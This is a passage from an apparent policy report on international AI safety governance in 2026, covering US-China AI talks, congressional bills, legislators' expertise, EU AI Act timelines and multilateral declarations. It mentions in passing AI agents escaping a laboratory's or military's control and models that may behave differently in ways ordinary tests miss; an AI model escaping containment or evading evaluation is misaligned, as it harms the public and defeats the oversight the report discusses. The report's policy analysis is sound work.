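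The letters show that some American legislators want common standards with China, but not that Congress as a whole does. Seventeen senators are far short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had a different priority and pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips, IANS reported. A government can restrict access to chips and negotiate on safety at the same time, but Chinese officials may then suspect that the safety rules are another way to slow China down.

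### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments were already discussing AI when most of the letters went out. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

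Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and the channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from Washington and Beijing that are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

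On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest they have come to a common standard, but neither side would have to adopt the other's practices. The dialogue doesn't include a commitment to slow development either, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

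Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted their countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

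This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new promise is vague. An officer who takes two seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved", and legislators at the IPU had already found that countries disagree about what meaningful human control requires.

| What legislators requested | Who asked | Position in late November 2026 |
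|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI emergencies or incidents | Meeks's group; the Problem Solvers also wanted incident reporting | Agreed, with the details unclear |
| Common standards or coordination on testing | All three letters on China | An exchange of practices expected |
| Human control of autonomous systems | Van Hollen's group | Agreed for major military operations, according to Bessent |
| Verification | Van Hollen's group | Nothing announced |
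| A mutual pause, for Trump to consider | Van Hollen's group | No commitment to slow down |
| A global framework | Ansari | Trump opposed global rules |

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed international regulation that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The letters probably did little to bring about the incident channel. Meeks's group asked for one only two days before Bessent proposed it, and the senators mentioned reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI. The requests that went beyond the government's plans, such as verification, remain unmet.

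### Restrictions on both sides

On 20 November, the day Bessent described the military agreement, Republicans Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. The Select Committee titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

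The chairmen compared the Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen think a model would be even harder to remove, since companies can download it, rename it and build it into other products. Their examples of companies using Chinese models include Airbnb and DoorDash. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies they examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

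The chairmen's recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, and working with allies on lasting rules. They also believe that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. If they are right, passing a common safety test would not be enough to satisfy them.

Their evidence can also support the opposite policy. They describe breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American ban on Chinese models would not have protected those banks, nor would it protect an American bank from an attacker abroad. A rule that every developer must test models for hacking capabilities before publishing them might have helped, but only if Chinese developers followed it.

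On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

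Export controls normally divide markets, but they could also lead to common standards, because a licensing office is well placed to require a safety test. If China refused licences to models that gave too much help with cyberattacks, and the United States applied a similar test to its own developers, the two countries could have matching rules without signing an agreement. The draft doesn't establish such a test, and officials could just as easily use the licences to favour Chinese companies.

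The United States tightened its own controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the curbs would test improving relations. So far, however, the two governments have kept talking about incidents despite their dispute over chips.

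### Contact between Congress and the National People's Congress

American and Chinese legislators have their own channels. The House began exchanges with the National People's Congress in 1999, and a 2004 US law set up a similar group for senators. Visits have become rare, though. A House delegation led by Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, went to Beijing in September 2025, the first from the House since 2019.

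The two legislatures are poorly matched. The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 members, who meet for a week or two each year, and it has never voted down a government bill. Its members can't press their government in public as Van Hollen's group did. But its chairman, Zhao Leji, ranks third in the Communist Party, so the senators led by Schumer who met him in 2023 were in effect speaking to the party leadership. An American visitor may therefore reach more powerful people than a Chinese visitor to Congress would, but have less power to promise anything in return.

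Sanctions make contact between American and Chinese legislators harder. In December 2020 the United States imposed travel bans on the 14 vice-chairs of the Chinese legislature's standing committee over the repression of Hong Kong. China has sanctioned several members of Congress, including Jim McGovern, who later signed Meeks's letter. It also sanctioned Rubio, one of the letter's two recipients, when he was a senator.

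All four letters of September 2026 went to the American executive rather than to Chinese legislators. Direct contact between the two countries' legislatures would be more useful for comparing laws. Their members could, for example, work out whether both countries mean the same thing by a "serious incident". Diplomats will need to settle that before the new channel can work.

### A network against a rival

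The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) brings legislators together to resist China's government rather than negotiate with it. Members of parliaments in eight countries launched it in June 2020, with Rubio as a co-chair. By 2024 it had hundreds of members in 35 countries, from both left and right.

The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) can work quickly. In July 2024 its members met in Taipei and agreed on a model resolution rejecting China's claim that a 1971 UN resolution had settled Taiwan's status. By the end of November, the Australian Senate, the Dutch and Canadian lower houses, the European Parliament and the British House of Commons had all passed similar motions. No AI text from an interparliamentary body has spread through national parliaments nearly as quickly. However, the motions were not binding and cost domestic companies nothing.

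Legislators evidently agree more easily when they have a common opponent. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) could use the same method to spread a standard clause on testing AI, and many countries might adopt it. But China would probably treat the clause as hostile, even if its content was reasonable. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that hackers working for Chinese state security had targeted more than 400 email accounts linked to IPAC.

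Legislators who want standards for democracies alone can use such a network, but those who want China to comply need either a forum that China accepts, such as the IPU, or talks between governments.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

In one arms control case, legislators made a rival's weapons safer. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were at risk of theft, sale or accident. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who had visited Moscow just after that August's failed coup, wanted the United States to pay to secure them. An early proposal failed because other members of Congress objected to sending aid abroad. Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, then won over their colleagues, and in November the Senate approved their amendment 86 to 8.

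The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget, although President George H. W. Bush's administration had not asked for the money. Over the next two decades the programme paid for the deactivation of about 7,600 warheads. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. Treaties already required many of the cuts, so legislators deserve only part of the credit. But the money helped the successor states make those cuts and brought American experts to the sites.

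The programme succeeded because its sponsors treated a rival's poor safety as a danger to Americans. The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory in Shanghai that can't contain its agents. Congress could pay for joint research on containing agents, or share tools that detect runaway agents but don't reveal how to build a better model.

The Soviet successor states, however, were short of money, whereas China can afford its own safety work and would probably not admit American inspectors in exchange for a grant. Cooperation also depended on good relations. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea.

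Nunn and Lugar also belonged to a group of senators who, from 1985, observed the American-Soviet arms talks in Geneva. This gave the Senate early knowledge of agreements it might later have to approve. Congress could ask for similar observers at the AI dialogue, which would require no concession from China.

### What do national-security exemptions leave out?

Negotiators can avoid much of the rivalry by exempting military and intelligence work. Both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention do this, but their exemptions differ in scope.

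| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Exempts AI systems for exclusively military or defence purposes | Leaves out national defence altogether |
| National security | Exempts AI systems for exclusively national-security purposes | Lets each party exempt activities related to protecting its national security |
| Limits on the exemption | A system that also has civilian uses must comply for those uses | Exempt security work must still respect international law and democratic institutions |

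The word "exclusively" makes the EU's exemption narrower than the convention's. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and an army, the EU's act applies to the hospital version. Under the convention, a government could argue that a much wider range of work was "related" to its security. But the convention restates that human-rights law still applies to governments' security services, while the EU's act leaves that to other laws.

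The negotiators had limited room to cover national security and defence. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its remit. The exemptions also made it easier for governments to accept the texts. Britain and the United States, which both have large intelligence services, signed the convention.

The drawback is that the rules leave out some of the gravest uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks by intelligence agencies, and AI in the command of nuclear forces. The promise that Bessent described in November covers part of this gap, but the presidents have announced no way to check whether it is being kept.

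Exempting military AI also leaves civilians exposed to accidents. If an agent built for a cyber command escaped, it could damage the same hospitals and water systems as a commercial one. Legislators could reduce this risk without regulating how armies fight. They could require every developer to test its model before handing it to the armed forces, and require governments to report through the incident channel when a military system gets out of control. Rivals would learn that something had gone wrong without learning the system's purpose.

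## Can legislatures deliver what their members agree abroad?

Legislatures can turn an international text on AI into law, but the members who agree to it abroad can rarely promise that their own legislature will do so. A clause on testing frontier models has to reach a vote, which depends on party leaders or ministers. It then needs support from members who know little about AI or worry about the cost to domestic companies. In the United States, support for a safety law grew quickly in autumn 2026, but Congress had not passed one by 4 December.

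### Who decides what gets a vote?

Suppose an opposition member of the British Parliament comes home from an IPU meeting with a clause that requires developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. The government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so the member can't make the House debate the clause. They can propose it as an amendment to a related government bill, or enter a ballot for one of the few slots reserved for members' own bills. A minister with the same clause could put it in a government bill and expect the government's majority to pass it.

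Legislators in the governing party can also fail to get their bills enacted. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to create an AI regulator in November 2023, when his party was in power. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed later that month when the prime minister called a general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and 18 months later a parliamentary committee was still asking the government for an AI bill.

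The other legislatures that matter most for AI have different bottlenecks:

| Legislature | Who decides which bills get a vote | What an ordinary member can do | Who can stop a bill that most members support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The majority party's leaders in each chamber | Introduce a bill; in the House, gather 218 signatures to force a vote | The president, by veto; 41 of the 100 senators, by refusing to end debate |
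| European Parliament | Its own political groups, once the European Commission has proposed a bill | Propose amendments | The Council, where national governments vote |
| UK Parliament | Mostly the government | Introduce a bill that has little chance of a debate; propose amendments | The government, by giving it no time |
| China's National People's Congress | The Communist Party leadership, through the standing committee | Propose a bill together with at least 29 other members | The party leadership |

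Of these legislatures, Congress is the most independent of its executive. This gives an individual member's bill a better chance of mattering, but it also makes American promises less reliable, because so many people can block a bill, even a safety law the president wants.

China's delegates can promise little themselves, but a rule that the party leadership wants is nearly certain to pass. In October 2025 the national legislature's standing committee added an article on AI to the country's cybersecurity law, and it took effect two months later.

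The European Parliament can rewrite a bill, but national governments must also accept the result. They did not agree on the draft AI liability law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help people claim compensation. Soares reported that Commissioner Síkela told the Parliament there had been "big reluctance" among governments in the Council and no prospect of an early agreement. If members had promised foreign colleagues a liability law, they could not have delivered it, even with a large majority in the Parliament.

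The more countries that must pass a clause, the less likely it is that all of them will. Suppose sponsors in four countries each have a 50% chance of passing the same clause, and success in one country doesn't affect the others. The chance that all four succeed is about 6%, but the chance that at least two do is about 69%. Legislators should therefore draft clauses that are useful as soon as two countries have them, and let other countries join later. They can also improve the odds in each country by sending delegations that include committee chairs and members of both the government and the opposition.

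### Is there enough political will in Congress?

In September 2026 the main obstacle in Washington was the Republican leadership. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). On 29 September, after lunch at the White House with the heads of several AI companies, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation.

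The Senate turned down a chance to act on the same day. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would:

- create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards
- give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
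- require developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

A single objection defeats a request of this kind, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected, so the episode doesn't show how a full vote would have gone. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But bipartisan talks had stalled by then, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

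Some Republicans wanted to go further than their leaders. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. They were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

State laws were also a sticking point for the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its provisions came from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would have required developers to commission independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill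 to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call reported that this had made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and some AI safety advocates.

Trahan has since published a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking. With the change, the bill may have become more acceptable to Democrats but lost its leading Republican.

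### What has changed since the midterm elections?

In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. They argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). AI safety has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

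The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of House members, started on 19 November. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The Republican support is notable because the White House opposes regulation, but 26 members are only 6% of the House, and a caucus can't bring a bill to the floor. It plans to arrange briefings from developers and independent experts, and to help members outside the relevant committees contribute to legislation. The founders cited polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it.

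By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and how much the government must approve.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main federal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
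| SAFE AI Act, draft | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards and block release |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | License each advanced model before release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It is also the first to let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, and to require a specified level of human oversight. Regulators could use these powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

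None of the bills is law, so an American legislator at an international meeting can't yet tell colleagues which test their countries should match. But this is a good time for foreign legislators to suggest shared definitions, because changing a draft is easier than amending a statute. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Beyer invited more comments from experts on the SAFE AI Act.

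The Democrats will still need Republican votes. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter that John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen (Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026)). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted. All pending bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

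Legislatures could start with what companies have already accepted. At the White House in September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary commitment with President Trump. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. Once the companies have hired auditors, they will find it harder to argue that a legal duty to do so is too expensive.

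### Why is it easier to agree abroad than at home?

The European Parliament's debate of 22 October 2026 showed how wide this gap can be. Speakers from across the political spectrum wanted binding international rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China and build on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and mandatory tests before AI systems go on sale. Earlier that month, the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

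But members disagreed about what Europe should do on its own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers were falling behind. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, saw no reason to treat AI companies differently from the manufacturer of a phone charger, which is held liable if the charger explodes. Brando Benifei had argued in an interview that the AI Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

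One explanation is that calling for a treaty costs companies nothing until governments have negotiated and ratified the text, whereas a liability law could cost them money within a few years. If this is the main reason, support for global rules will shrink as the rules become more concrete.

A more encouraging explanation is that a global rule also binds competitors. A member who fears that European developers will lose business to American and Chinese companies could sincerely oppose a European testing rule and support a worldwide one. This argument is weaker for products sold in Europe, where the AI Act also applies to foreign sellers, than for sales in other markets or for what developers do before release.

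Legislators who hold this view could write a duty that takes effect only when other countries have passed an equivalent. American states have used this kind of condition in their agreement to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only when the participating states hold a majority of electoral votes. Every country might then wait for the others. Legislators would reduce that risk if they set a fixed date for the most urgent duties and made only the expensive ones depend on other countries acting.

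### Do legislators know enough about AI?

Most legislators probably don't know enough to judge a safety test. The best account comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. Its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, including members of both houses and the devolved legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. They mostly used chatbots for simple tasks, such as help with a speech.

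UK parliamentarians' offices could offer them little help. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks, a belief that gives a legislator little reason to vote for compulsory tests.

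The 80–85% figure is a campaigner's impression, since ControlAI did not test the legislators it briefed. It is also at least 18 months old, and legislators have had many reasons to learn about AI since then. But those who accept a briefing may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the average member could have known even less.

After briefings of about 45 minutes, about one in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, acknowledging concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most powerful systems. Legislators therefore seem willing to endorse a strong statement about AI without knowing much about it, but their lack of knowledge makes it harder for them to write the law that should follow. This may be one reason their international declarations contain serious warnings but few specific duties.

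Legislators elsewhere also want help. The IPU reports that when Zambia's National Assembly surveyed its members and staff, 59% indicated an understanding of ethical considerations, 47% indicated an understanding of privacy concerns, and 92% wanted continuous training. Respondents who understood privacy might still struggle with a report on whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

International organisations agree that this is a widespread problem. UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says that the speed and scale of AI development test the capacity of every governing institution. The Istanbul motion of April 2026 recognised that many parliaments face "significant capacity challenges" and said that regular exchanges between them are essential (IPU (2026)). The IPU provides training and guidance, and UNDP's *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires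 future-proofed parliaments* offers resources to track AI's risks, support public hearings and help members and committees specialise.

Specialisation is probably the most useful of these, because a legislature needs only a few members whom their colleagues trust, and staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee on AI with its own resources, and Van Hollen suggested a joint committee of both chambers. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote detailed technical reports for members, until it closed the office in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

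Small parliaments can't easily afford such an office, but several could share one. Its staff could examine a proposed test once and explain it to members in each country. This would also make common standards more likely, since the legislators would all start from the same technical advice.

### Can legislation keep up with AI?

The EU's AI Act took more than four years to get from proposal to enforceable duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Some of its other duties will take more than seven. The table shows the Act's timetable alongside the main models OpenAI released up to August 2025.

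| Date | EU AI Act | OpenAI's releases |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| November 2022 | National governments and the Parliament are still working on their positions | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Parliament has yet to vote on its position | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | |
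| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | |
| December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk systems apply, 16 months later than planned | |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws cover, a year later than planned | |

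The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT became popular, and a faster law might have left them out. But the rules came late for the models that had prompted them. They began to apply almost two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared and five days before GPT-5 did.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in 2026, delayed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The last date in the table matters for hospitals because it applies to much medical software. If it applies to the software that reads chest scans, the maker will have had more than seven years from the proposal to prepare.

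An American law could also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. For comparison, a Chinese open-weight model approached the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview after only about five months.

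The same bill would provide a partial remedy by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, while the more complicated rules came later. The AI Act provides another by letting the Commission change the computing threshold for the riskiest models without a new law. The Parliament and national governments can object to a change, but they don't have to pass one. Legislators who delegate this detail have less control over the rules, though they were unlikely to update the threshold every year themselves.

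Legislatures can also act quickly in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 became law six days after ministers introduced it. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who cosponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. A law written that quickly could easily be bad. This is a good reason for legislators to agree on clauses in advance, even when they can't pass them, because several countries could then use the same text after the same accident.

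### What do lobbying and turnover change?

Technology companies try to influence legislators. García Martínez reported that several of the British parliamentarians and staff whom ControlAI met said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. ControlAI was lobbying them too, so this account comes from a rival lobbying group. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* magazine published the following year. The EU's final AI Act does not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk. But France, Germany and Italy also resisted strict rules for these models, so OpenAI may have made little difference.

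American companies also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate. Hashim and colleagues expect far more spending in the 2028 elections than in the 2026 midterms.

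These sums show that the companies think legislators' decisions matter, but there is little evidence that money has changed votes on AI safety. A politician may oppose regulation because of a donation, or receive the donation because they already opposed regulation. It would be stronger evidence if members changed their positions after a fund spent money against a colleague. Legislators can make such changes easier to spot by publishing their meetings with companies and campaigners, along with any draft clauses they receive.

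Turnover is easier to document, though its effect on AI laws is also uncertain. In the British election eight months after the first AI Safety Summit, 335 of the 650 people elected to the House of Commons had never sat there before. Dragoş Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act with Benifei, left the Parliament in July 2024, weeks before the act took effect. Thom Tillis, the Republican US senator who rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax" and suggested turning some industry rules into law, is retiring.

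Elections can also remove opponents of a law, as supporters of the American bills hope the midterms have done. An agreement is safest when it doesn't depend on one enthusiast. Delegations can include permanent parliamentary staff, who remain after an election and can explain what the previous members agreed and why.

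## Would governments, safety institutes and standards bodies do it better?

Governments can commit their countries to an agreement, and safety institutes and standards bodies know far more about AI than most legislators do. This makes them better placed than any interparliamentary body to write common safety standards. But by early December 2026 they had not created a common legal duty for developers either, and they still depend on legislatures to make their promises binding and to pay for testing.

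| Initiative | Who takes part | Legal force | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders or ministers of 21 countries, and the European Commission | None | Open to more leaders, with no deadline |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | None | A common framework for testing, with no deadline |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | None, as it is a forum for discussion | Second session in May 2027 |
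| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | Government testing bodies | None as a network | Make members' tests more comparable |
| ISO and IEC standards on AI | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Review of the main standard by the end of 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US government and leading American companies | None | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

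### What heads of government have promised

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the September statement. They began with 22 leaders, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

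- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

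The first request is incomplete because a test is only mandatory if somebody can punish a developer for skipping it, and companies can't punish themselves. Most of the signatories belong to governments that could propose a law at home imposing such penalties, but they did not promise to do so.

Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris declaration, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted seven weeks later. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists six other governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

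*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Three years earlier, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories according to *International deal to mitigate AI risks rings a little hollow* (Wood, 2023). The newer texts are more specific, but they lack the signatures of the two countries that matter most.

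In Paris, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is important because a developer may use its most capable model internally long before releasing it, when a rule about release would not yet apply. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols.

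The promise on independent testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that refuses outside testing today could argue that it had kept this promise without changing anything. The signatories committed to sharing information about incidents, but saw value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc.

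Even the published texts differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments and includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, that is missing from the Dutch list. It also omits "verification" from the urgent priorities, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it. Parties to a treaty would have agreed on an authentic text before signing.

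Britain plans to continue this work when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) confirmed after the Paris meeting that Britain would take international AI standards to the G20, which would bring the United States and China back into the discussion. Britain is also working with individual countries, and three days after Paris it issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

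### The UN's forum

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, which is still about 18 times as many as signed in Paris.

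The results were correspondingly general. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and risks, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None amounts to a safety test or a prohibition, although UN secretary-general António Guterres had named red lines as one of his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings.

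The two people who led the Dialogue's work on safety, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wanted more. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They wanted the UN to assemble a common baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, ISO's standards and companies' 2024 Seoul commitments. This would save years of negotiation but would not supply the thresholds. The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company set its own thresholds.

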